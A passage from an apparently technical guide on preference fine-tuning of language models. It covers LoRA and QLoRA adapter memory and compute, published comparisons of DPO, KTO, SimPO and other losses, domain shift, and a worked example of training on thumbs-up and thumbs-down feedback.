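At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 5) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 5) and (6, 10). Both rows are multiples of (3, 5), so the adapter can change every weight in the matrix, but not independently. Each additional rank adds another product of a column and a row, and a rank of 4,096 would allow any change.

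The full matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the number in the full matrix.

Before training, the software fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. Their product is zero, so the policy starts out identical to the original model. If both were zero, neither would receive a gradient and training could not begin. The software multiplies the product by α/r before adding it to W₀, so setting α to 32 and r to 16 doubles it. After training, developers can merge the scaled product into W₀, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

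### Four-bit frozen weights

Because training never changes the frozen weights, a developer can store them less precisely. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced them from 16 bits each to about four. The method splits the weights into blocks of 64, divides each weight by the largest absolute value in its block, and rounds the result to one of 16 levels. If that largest value is 0.08, a weight of 0.030 becomes 0.375, which rounds to a level of about 0.338, and the software later restores the weight as 0.027. Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so the levels are closer together near zero, where most of the weights are.

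To undo the scaling, the software must also store each block's largest value. Each of these values takes 32 bits, which adds 0.5 bits per weight. Compressing them reduces this to 0.127 bits, for a total of about 4.13 bits per weight.

For each multiplication, the software converts the stored weights back to 16 bits. Gradients pass through these weights to the adapter, which stays at 16 bits. The method reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on one GPU. Dettmers and colleagues reported no loss of quality, but *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that they did not establish that the method matches full 16-bit training at 33 and 65 billion parameters.

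### The memory budget for DPO

A common set-up for training uses 16 bytes per trainable weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen 16-bit weight needs only its own 2 bytes. For an 8-billion-parameter model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1, rank-16 adapters on every matrix in every layer have about 42 million weights. DPO then needs roughly this much memory, in gigabytes:

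| | Full training | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy weights, including any adapter | 16 | 16.1 | 4.2 |
| Gradients | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Precise copy and optimiser averages | 96 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reference model | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 144 | 16.7 | 4.8 |

Nearly all of the saving comes from the gradients and optimiser data. Raising the rank to 256 would add only about 10 gigabytes. The figure for full training is realistic, because *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) notes that a 7-billion-parameter model can need over 100 gigabytes even without a reference model. The QLoRA figure is slightly low. Implementations usually keep the tables that convert between tokens and vectors at 16 bits, which adds about 1.6 gigabytes.

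Training with an adapter needs no extra memory for the reference model because the frozen weights serve as the reference model. For each batch, the software computes the log-probabilities once with the adapter on and once with it off. The calculation with the adapter off needs no gradients. In the stale bread example, response A has a log-probability of −40 nats with the adapter on and −42 with it off, so its log-ratio is +2.

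Switching off the adapters gives the intended reference model only if the frozen weights are that model's. If a developer also used an adapter for SFT, switching off both adapters would give the pretrained model instead. The simplest solution is to merge the SFT adapter into the frozen weights before adding a new one for DPO.

KTO and the KL penalty in reinforcement learning can use the same method. In principle, one frozen model with three adapters could replace the four models of classic RLHF. It would act as the policy, value model or reward model depending on which adapter is on, and as the reference model when all three are off.

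*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) stored the reference log-probabilities in advance for DPO. With full training, doing this would save 16 of the 144 gigabytes.

The budget leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps to compute gradients. These grow with batch size and response length, and adapters do little to reduce them, so the saving in practice is smaller than the table suggests.

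### Computing time

Adapters save less computing than memory. For each matrix, full training does three multiplications that take about the same amount of computing: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. An adapter removes the last and adds a few small ones. By this count, from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), training with adapters takes slightly more than two thirds as much computing as full training. Standard DPO also runs a forward pass through the reference model, which adapters don't change, so the saving is closer to a quarter.

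The effect of adapters on training time varies. Hu and colleagues measured a 25% speed-up on GPT-3. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that standard implementations tended to be slower than full training at the same batch size. An adapter can still save time if the memory it frees allows larger batches or fewer GPUs.

### Early comparisons with full training

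Biderman and colleagues used SFT to train Llama 2 7B on programming and mathematics, both with adapters and with full training, choosing the best learning rate for each method. After four passes over the data, a rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of programming problems, a rank-64 adapter 41.7% and a rank-256 adapter 49.8%. Full training peaked at 49.7%. In mathematics, a rank-64 adapter nearly matched full training, scoring 62.4% against 64.2%.

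Adapters did worse when the researchers continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. Even at rank 256, the best mathematics score was 20.3%, compared with 29.3% for full training. The researchers also found that full training on programming text produced weight updates with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. This shows that full training doesn't usually produce a low-rank update, though a good one may still exist.

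The adapters also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After SFT on programming, the average score on three tests of common sense and science was 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full training. This was partly because the adapter had learned less, but a rank-256 adapter matched full training on programming and still forgot less. In mathematics, full training gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

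When trained on a general mixture of instructions and conversations, even low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge. Preference training is usually more like this kind of training than like pretraining.

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested adapters in RLHF itself. They trained reward models and policies based on Google's PaLM 2, with a larger PaLM 2 as the judge. For reward models, the rank made no consistent difference. These are results for the policies:

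| Policy | Harmless responses | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 75.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85% |
| Adapter, rank 4 | 96.7% | 60.1% | 84.2% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% |
| Full training | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87% |

The rank-16 adapter came close to full training on all three tasks. The paper's main comparison slightly favours adapters, because it uses the rank that produced the best policy for each task. The smallest PaLM 2 did much worse with an adapter than with full training, winning 31.7% of comparisons on Reddit summaries instead of 48.4%. The 31.7% could be a misprint, since the paper gives the same figure for a second summarisation dataset.

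Training with adapters used 43% to 74% of the usual peak memory for the reward models and 74% to 80% for the policies. The saving was smaller for policies because reinforcement learning also has to generate responses and hold other models in memory. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a similar result with PPO on LLaMA 7B, where adapters matched or slightly beat full training.

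### When adapters match full training

By 2025, the evidence on whether adapters work as well as full training seemed contradictory. Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which they do, testing ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and tuning the learning rate separately for each case. In SFT on typical instruction and reasoning datasets, high-rank adapters learned as much from each example as full training did, provided that two conditions held.

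The adapters have to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward blocks, which hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, and many projects still do the same. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward blocks, though both had about 250 million weights.

The adapter must also have enough capacity for the data. Earlier research suggests that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and a language model's loss on typical text is about 1 bit per token. With 500 tokens per example, 10,000 examples contain about 5 million bits, which is roughly the capacity of a rank-1 adapter on the 8-billion-parameter model. A million examples contain 500 million bits and would need a rank of about 95. This estimate is high, because a model doesn't have to memorise its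 training data to learn from it. When an adapter runs out of capacity, training slows down rather than stopping.

Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity. A policy-gradient method learns from one advantage per response, which carries roughly one bit regardless of the response's length. One Thinking Machines experiment used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, or about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B, with about 3 million weights, matched full training.

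The same argument seems reasonable for DPO when the pairs are sampled from the current policy, since a preference label also carries at most one bit. But stored responses by other models contain information beyond the label, and DPO can teach the model their formatting and habits, as the delta learning experiments showed. The Thinking Machines experiments didn't include a preference loss, so they don't show how much rank DPO needs.

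On a set of 10,000 reasoning examples, adapters also fell further behind full training as batch size grew, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so the weakness may not matter much in practice.

### Later tests of reinforcement learning

Some later results conflict with the finding that rank 1 is enough. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and reported an average accuracy of 44.9% for full training, 42.5% for standard LoRA and 40.5% for LoRA at rank 1. It recommends modified adapters instead.

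*Structure Over Scale* (2026) found that training can also fail when the rank is too high. When Qwen3 8B was trained with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, a rank-64 adapter worked with a batch size of 64 but collapsed at 128 and 256, and a rank-256 adapter stayed near the lowest possible score throughout. The collapsed adapters used only a small fraction of their nominal rank. Thinking Machines had seen nearly identical progress at different ranks with the base version of the same model and a related dataset. The results may differ because Thinking Machines chose the best learning rate for each rank, while the later study used a common training protocol.

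*SRPO* (2026) reported a result closer to the 2025 one. It trained a policy by on-policy distillation, and a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on AIME 2024, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. For reinforcement learning, it therefore makes sense to start with a low or moderate rank and small batches, and to raise the rank only if a test shows a benefit.

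### The learning rate

The wrong learning rate can easily make adapters look worse than they are. Across 14 Llama and Qwen models, Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter was 9.8 times the best rate for full training, and perhaps 15 times for runs of under about 100 steps. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 100 times the usual rate for full training. Dividing the adapter's update by its rank, r, keeps the best rate nearly the same at every rank.

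Full training tolerates a poorly chosen learning rate better than LoRA does. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method. Full training scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6% at learning rates chosen in advance. Both rates turned out to be four times too high, which lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full training's by only 0.2. The learning rate could therefore account for the whole gap between the two methods.

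The same problem affects claims about improved adapters. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on LoRA and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine of the newer variants and ordinary LoRA separately, the best scores were within 1 to 2% of one another, though some variants needed a learning rate ten times lower. These were SFT experiments, so they don't rule out an advantage in reinforcement learning.

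Ferrara and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on adapters in DPO. They compared a rank-32 adapter with full training on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. At ten times the full-training learning rate, the adapter amplified a bias in the data almost exactly as much as full training did (0.95 and 0.99 on two measures, versus 0.96 and 0.99 for full training). At forty times the rate, it amplified the bias more. They recommend using about ten times the full-training rate and no higher, and repeating the comparison on any new model.

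Published DPO settings vary far more than this rule would suggest. The table includes a study of separate preferences by Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, and *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026):

| Study | Rank | α | Matrices adapted | DPO learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
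| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | 16 | 32 | Attention | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Ferrara and colleagues | 32 | 64 | All layers | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | 128 | 256 | Attention | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | 16 | 32 | Attention | 10⁻⁴ |

All four set α to twice the rank, so differences in scaling can't explain the 200-fold range of learning rates. The lowest is typical for full training and is probably too low for an adapter. The highest performed best on held-out data, but the search started at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which excluded the rate that Ferrara and colleagues recommend. DPO with full training often uses 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so ten times that, 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, is a sensible starting range for adapters. Three of the studies adapted only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines found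 to be the weaker choice.

Full training may still be preferable for very small models, where memory is rarely a problem. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. After DPO, full training reached 90.1% and a rank-8 adapter 88.5%. The adapter saved no noticeable time on their hardware. They ran each setting only once, and the responses in each preference pair were just the right and wrong labels, so the result is weak evidence about chat. The next section covers a 2026 comparison of adapters with full training at 3 billion parameters.

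### One adapter per preference

Adapters are small enough that a developer can train a separate one for each kind of preference. Vodrahalli and colleagues started with 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o suggest why the user had chosen one response over the other. They grouped the 4,469 different reasons into 21 categories, such as clarity, conciseness and humour. For each category, they used half of the matching comparisons to train an adapter with DPO, first for Qwen2 7B and then for Ministral 8B.

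An AI judge scored responses to the held-out prompts against three desirable and three undesirable features, so scores could range from −3 to +3. Vodrahalli and colleagues report a significant improvement for nearly 40% of preferences. Their detailed results show significant rises in 14 of the 42 combinations of model and preference and significant falls in 3, so a third improved significantly and 40% changed significantly in either direction. Conciseness rose by 0.59 on Qwen2 and 0.74 on Ministral. Training for conciseness also cut average response length by about 60%, a result that doesn't depend on a judge.

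The study gives three possible reasons why the other adapters failed: some categories had few examples, the settings were the same for every category, and LoRA is better at changing style than at teaching facts. The amount of data can't be the main reason, because humour improved on both models with only about 126 training pairs, while clarity got worse on Ministral with about 4,400. A more likely explanation is that some categories describe a much more specific change than others. Almost half of all comparisons counted as preferences for clarity, so those pairs probably differed in many other ways too. The study didn't include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether using adapters caused the failures.

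Separate adapters take little storage space. A rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 84 megabytes, so 21 of them take 1.8 gigabytes, compared with 336 gigabytes for 21 complete models. A server can keep one copy of the frozen weights in memory and use different adapters for different requests in the same batch. Merging an adapter into the weights makes each response slightly faster, but that copy of the weights can then no longer be shared with other adapters.

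Vodrahalli and colleagues propose personalising a model by describing each user as a weighted combination of the 21 preferences, which would leave only 21 numbers to estimate from that user's ratings, but they didn't test this. Adding two adapters together adds their changes to the weights, but the resulting behaviour may not be a simple mixture of the two, and some preferences, such as conciseness and thoroughness, conflict.

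## Controlled comparisons and the choice of method

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the losses they tested, and the researchers often tuned other losses less carefully than their own. Three studies from 2026 compare existing losses in the same set-up.

### Eight losses with equal tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses on preference pairs. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, so they depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT are pointwise, with separate terms that raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's. Cal-DPO also keeps a pairwise term.

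The researchers tried at least six values of beta for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and the experiments took about 651 GPU-days. They also gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and its own beta to match the other methods. Adding the SFT stage alone raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 3.1 8B from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%.

These are the best scores after full tuning. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks:

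| Loss | Type | Llama 3.2 3B, chat | Llama 3.1 8B, chat | Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
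| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the worst pairwise loss beat the best pointwise one by 3.6 points. A random ranking of the eight losses would put the four pairwise ones on top only once in 70 tries. The split was the same on Mistral 7B. At 3 billion parameters the evidence is mixed. The pairwise losses took the top four places on Arena-Hard, with an average lead of 1.4 points, but the two groups did not differ on MT-Bench. On Reddit summaries, an easier task for the same 3B model, models trained with seven of the eight losses won more than 90% of comparisons, and the best loss was pointwise.

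The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons that use the same scoring formula in both kinds of loss. ORPO and ASFT both use odds, but their scores differed by 7.4 points on the 8B model. With AlphaPO's formula, the pairwise version led by 2.4 points on the 14B mathematics model but by only 0.2 on the 7B one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of SFT data, from 1% to 100% of 207,865 conversations. With 5% to 10% of the data, about 10,000 to 21,000 conversations, the models reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it. A team with a limited budget can therefore stop collecting SFT examples quite early.

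### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues point to prompt-specific bias to explain why it matters whether a loss depends on the gap between two responses' scores. A model's scores for all the responses to one prompt can be high or low together, for reasons unrelated to which response is better. Adding the same amount to both scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one.

Suppose the chosen response on stale bread always scores 2 more than the rejected one, while the level of both scores varies. With beta at 1, the two kinds of loss push on the scores like this:

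| Chosen and rejected scores | DPO-style loss | ASFT-style loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | chosen up 0.12, rejected down 0.12 | chosen up 0.05, rejected down 0.73 |
| 1 and −1 | chosen up 0.12, rejected down 0.12 | chosen up 0.27, rejected down 0.27 |
| −1 and −3 | chosen up 0.12, rejected down 0.12 | chosen up 0.73, rejected down 0.05 |

The model ranks the pair correctly in all three rows. The pointwise loss still pushes the scores strongly in the first and last rows, mostly toward zero. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, this uses up capacity needed for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. A very small model can't learn the hard pairs under either loss, and a large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, so the pairwise loss should have an advantage between these two extremes.

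The study tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, using artificial prompts. Without added bias, every loss reached the same accuracy. With both scores raised for half of the prompts, the pairwise and binary losses overlapped at one hidden unit, the pairwise losses led at three, and the difference vanished above four. Results from real 8B models also fit the account, since the models trained with pairwise losses kept more of the prompt-level bias. But the study has no independent measure of how hard a task is for a given model, so the account can't yet be used to predict where the gap will appear.

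The eight losses did not include KTO, but they did include APO-Zero, which is similar. If KTO's two weights are equal and its reference point is fixed at zero, its loss differs from APO-Zero's only by a constant, so the two give identical updates. Ordinary KTO subtracts one reference point for a whole batch, which can't cancel a bias specific to one prompt. KTO therefore probably has the same problem, but nobody has tested it in this set-up. All eight losses were used to train on paired data, so the result is a reason to use the pairing when it exists, but doesn't help a team whose data is unpaired.

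### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, made about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 models that had already been through instruction training. The preference pairs came from self-play on 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and the test used 1,319 others. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the expected format, while lenient marking also accepts it in other formats:

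| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 3B, lenient | 7B | 7B, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Under strict marking, SimPO goes from worst at the three smaller sizes to best at 7 billion parameters. Under lenient marking it comes fourth of five at 7B, so much of the reversal comes from formatting. Li acknowledges that format contributes. The 3B results are harder still to interpret, because the untrained model solved 62.9% of the problems but wrote most of its answers in the wrong format. SFT and DPO appear to improve the model under strict marking but to lower its score by about 20 points under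 lenient marking.

SimPO's settings may explain some of its poor results. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.5. At those values, the reward gap reaches the required margin only when the chosen response's average log-probability is 5 nats per token higher than the rejected one's. Hardly any pair can reach that difference, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart. The SimPO paper mostly used a beta of 2 to 2.5.

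The 7B figures also come from effectively one run per method, because a software bug gave every run the same data order regardless of its random seed. Li fixed the bug and repeated the 1.5B runs and some of the 3B runs, but not the 7B runs. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B is 26 problems out of 1,319.

Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 losses, including plain DPO, five times each. No loss beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. DPO averaged 49.8%, KTO 50.5% and ORPO, the highest, 53.9%. The test was strict because Li made 19 comparisons. With the usual variation between runs, a loss needed a lead of roughly 6 points to reach significance, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of 3 or 4 points. Li also used default settings throughout. The experiment is good evidence that changing the loss doesn't produce large, dependable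 gains, but much weaker evidence that all the losses perform equally well.

**Adapters and full training.** Li used adapters at 7B and full training at the smaller sizes, so adapters might have caused the reversal. To test this, Li trained the 3B model both ways. SFT scored 18.4% with full training and 18.0% with a rank-16 adapter. DPO scored 14.4% and 16.0%, though its two full-training runs differed by 4 points. SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. Adapters made no visible difference, but nearly all the scores at this size reflect format errors. Oddly, two of the three adapter scores also match Li's original full-training runs to the second decimal place. A test at 7B, where the reversal happened, would settle the question, but full training at that size didn't fit on Li's hardware.

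The differences between methods hardly carried over to other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.5 points apart on MATH, a set of competition problems. On three tests of general reasoning, no trained model differed from the untrained one by more than 0.3 points on average.

### Moving to a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, studied what happens when the available preferences cover one kind of text but the model is needed for another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B with adapters. In the main test, the human preferences were about summaries of Reddit posts, and the models had to summarise news articles.

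The researchers also tried making data for the new domain. Llama 3.3 70B wrote responses to the new prompts, and these became the chosen responses. The existing human-written ones became the rejected responses. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's win rates on news against human-written summaries, with the better result where a method ran both with and without SFT first:

| Method | Reddit data only | AI-made data for news |
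|---|---|---|
| SFT | 36.1% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 47.6% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 80.2% |

Changing the data raised every method's score by at least 20 points. With the new data, the methods scored within 5 points of one another, and plain SFT scored highest. Most of the benefit came from the data's domain rather than the larger model's skill. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote data for Reddit posts instead, DPO reached only 62.9% on news. A tenth of the news data worked about as well as all of it.

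The size of these gains should be treated with some caution because GPT-5-nano was the judge. In a sample of the training pairs, it preferred the 70B model's summary to the human-written one 96.5% of the time. The policy learned to write like the 70B model rather than the human writers, and the test then compared its summaries with human-written ones.

The policy's summaries also became less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and scored how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning that all 16 were the same. With Reddit data, SFT scored 0.46 and DPO 0.24. With AI-made data, SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO all fell to 0.07 or 0.08, while GRPO scored 0.25. About 10% of the policy's summaries now followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human-written ones. The 70B model used the template just as often, so the policy had learned it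 from that model.

The choice of loss mattered more in one safety test. Olmo reached a safety score of 95.6% on requests about violence after SFT on AI-generated data. Adding DPO on the same data cut the score to 63.1%, while adding KTO or ORPO kept it above 95%. Llama showed no comparable drop. A team that runs DPO after safety training should therefore repeat its safety tests afterwards, even if the preference data is about safety.

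### Why studies disagree about KTO

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that KTO matches or beats DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) also put KTO first on MT-Bench and on every academic benchmark it used except one. Later results are more mixed:

| Study | Models | Data | Learning rates | KTO compared with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, 1.4B to 30B | public pairs, split into single labels | same for both | equal after SFT, often better without it |
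| Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | pairs scored by one reward model | tuned separately | 65.8% and 70.5% at 8B, 68.9% and 81.7% at 70B |
| Li | Qwen 2.5, 0.5B to 7B | school mathematics | same for both | 2 points ahead at 1.5B, 4 behind at 7B |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B | summaries, advice, safety | 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO, 10⁻⁵ for DPO | on Llama's news summaries, behind with Reddit preferences and ahead with AI-made data; ahead on safety in some runs |

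KTO outperformed DPO most clearly on the original Llama models without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where DPO led to rambling responses. Few teams now start preference training from such models.

NVIDIA's data also suited DPO. A single reward model labelled every pair and later judged the results, so the labels contained no noise or disagreement, and KTO's creators expect DPO to perform better in that case. Each rejected response was also a random one from the same model. Many were probably decent, yet KTO treated them all as bad, whereas DPO only learned that the chosen response was better.

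Differences in tuning could explain much of what Karouzos and colleagues found. KTO had a learning rate less than a tenth of DPO's, although its creators recommend a higher one. A model that changes less during training will gain less on the training task and lose less elsewhere. The greater variety of KTO's outputs after training on Reddit data (0.41 against DPO's 0.24) may be due only to its lower learning rate.

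The evaluations also used different measures. The original KTO paper reported its largest gain in mathematics, while NVIDIA measured how often its reward model preferred the new responses in chat.

NVIDIA's comparison is the most convincing of the four for teams with clean pairs, because NVIDIA tuned each method separately and measured exactly what the labels recorded. DPO is therefore the better default for pairs. The main argument for KTO is that it can learn from labels that DPO can't use.

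### Matching the method to the data

The data in hand rules out most methods before computing power comes into it:

| Data in hand | One GPU | Several GPUs | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO with an adapter | DPO in rounds, with fresh pairs each time | the two responses differ in the way that matters |
| Single labels, roughly balanced | KTO with an adapter and equal weights | a reward model trained on the labels, then DPO on pairs it selects | the labels reflect the response and not only the prompt |
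| Single labels, very unbalanced | KTO with a higher weight on the rarer label | the same, plus new responses to badly rated prompts | enough of the rarer label to keep some for testing |
| Prompts only | SFT or DPO on responses from a stronger model | reinforcement learning against a strong judge or reward model | people check a sample, and some loss of variety is acceptable |
| Checkable answers | SFT on correct solutions, or DPO on correct and incorrect ones | reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | the model already solves some of the problems |

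Reinforcement learning is missing from the first row because a team with only pairs must first train a reward model on them. At NVIDIA, Sun and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with such a reward model to using the original judge directly. On Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning against the judge won 78.6% of comparisons with the SFT model, and DPO won 70.5%. Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the pairs won only 57.3%, and the model's true quality fell while its score from the reward model kept rising. The team made no special effort to train a good reward model, so this is a warning about the simple version of the method. Repeated rounds helped both kinds of training. After three rounds against the judge, the 70B model won 93.8% of comparisons on AlpacaEval prompts.

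Li's results support the condition in the last row. At 1.5 billion parameters, a form of GRPO reached 58.0% on GSM8K, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. It used two GPUs and took about six times as long as SFT. At 0.5 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than DPO and took about 46 times as long, probably because so small a model produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

### A worked case

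Suppose a team runs an assistant built on an 8-billion-parameter model. It has 2,000 responses with a thumbs-up, 20,000 with a thumbs-down, and one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Almost none of the responses share a prompt, which rules out DPO and makes KTO the natural choice. With an adapter, the model fits in memory with plenty of room for long conversations.

The first job is to find out what the thumbs measure. The team could train a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone. If it does well, the labels partly reflect the topic. Suppose it reveals this pattern:

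| Topic | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 400 | 9,600 |
| Small talk | 800 | 1,200 |
| Everything else | 800 | 9,200 |

By the usual rule, a thumbs-up should have about ten times the weight of a thumbs-down. That balances the dataset as a whole but not each topic, so prompt-specific bias appears again, this time in the labels. In small talk, the good labels would have a total weight of 8,000 against 1,200 for the bad ones, and training would favour almost anything the model writes there. In coding, the totals would be 4,000 and 9,600, and training would make most of its answers less likely.

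A simple remedy is to keep 1.5 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up in each topic. That leaves 2,000 good and 3,000 bad responses, and weighting the good ones by 1.5 restores the balance in every topic. The smaller dataset also cuts computing by more than three quarters. However, it leaves 17,000 thumbs-down unused, so the team should also train on the full dataset and compare the results.

Hugging Face's KTO software (version 1.10.0 as of August 2026) takes a prompt, a response and a true-or-false label, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings need almost no conversion. It accepts ordinary text and chat transcripts, including tool calls and images. It also offers an unpaired version of APO-Zero, which needs no estimate of the reference point, and supports both LoRA and QLoRA. One optional memory-saving component doesn't work with adapters in KTO training.

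With the full dataset, only one response in 11 has a thumbs-up. If each update uses 16 responses, 22% of updates will contain no thumbs-up responses. With 64 the figure is 0.2%, so 64 or more is a better choice. The software should still process at least four responses at a time. With a beta of 0.1, 10⁻⁶ is a sensible starting learning rate. Adapters often need a higher rate than full training, so the team can also try values up to 5 × 10⁻⁶, the top of Hugging Face's recommended range. KTO also takes longer than DPO. On a 7B model with adapters, Li's runs took about 7.7 hours with KTO and 6 with DPO.

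Before training, the team should set aside the data from a tenth of its users. This would provide roughly 200 good and 2,000 bad responses for checking that the implicit rewards separate the two groups. That check can't show whether the new model's responses are better, so people also need to compare the old and new models' responses to fresh prompts without knowing which is which. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. A model trained with SFT on only the thumbs-up responses would be a useful third model to compare, because training it takes little compute and KTO ought to outperform it.

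If KTO doesn't win, the team can still use the prompts whose responses got a thumbs-down by having a stronger model write a new response to each one and having people check a sample. The team can then pair each new response with the one the user disliked and train on the pairs with DPO. Because AI-generated data made the news summaries so alike, the team should check whether the model has started to give every answer the same structure.
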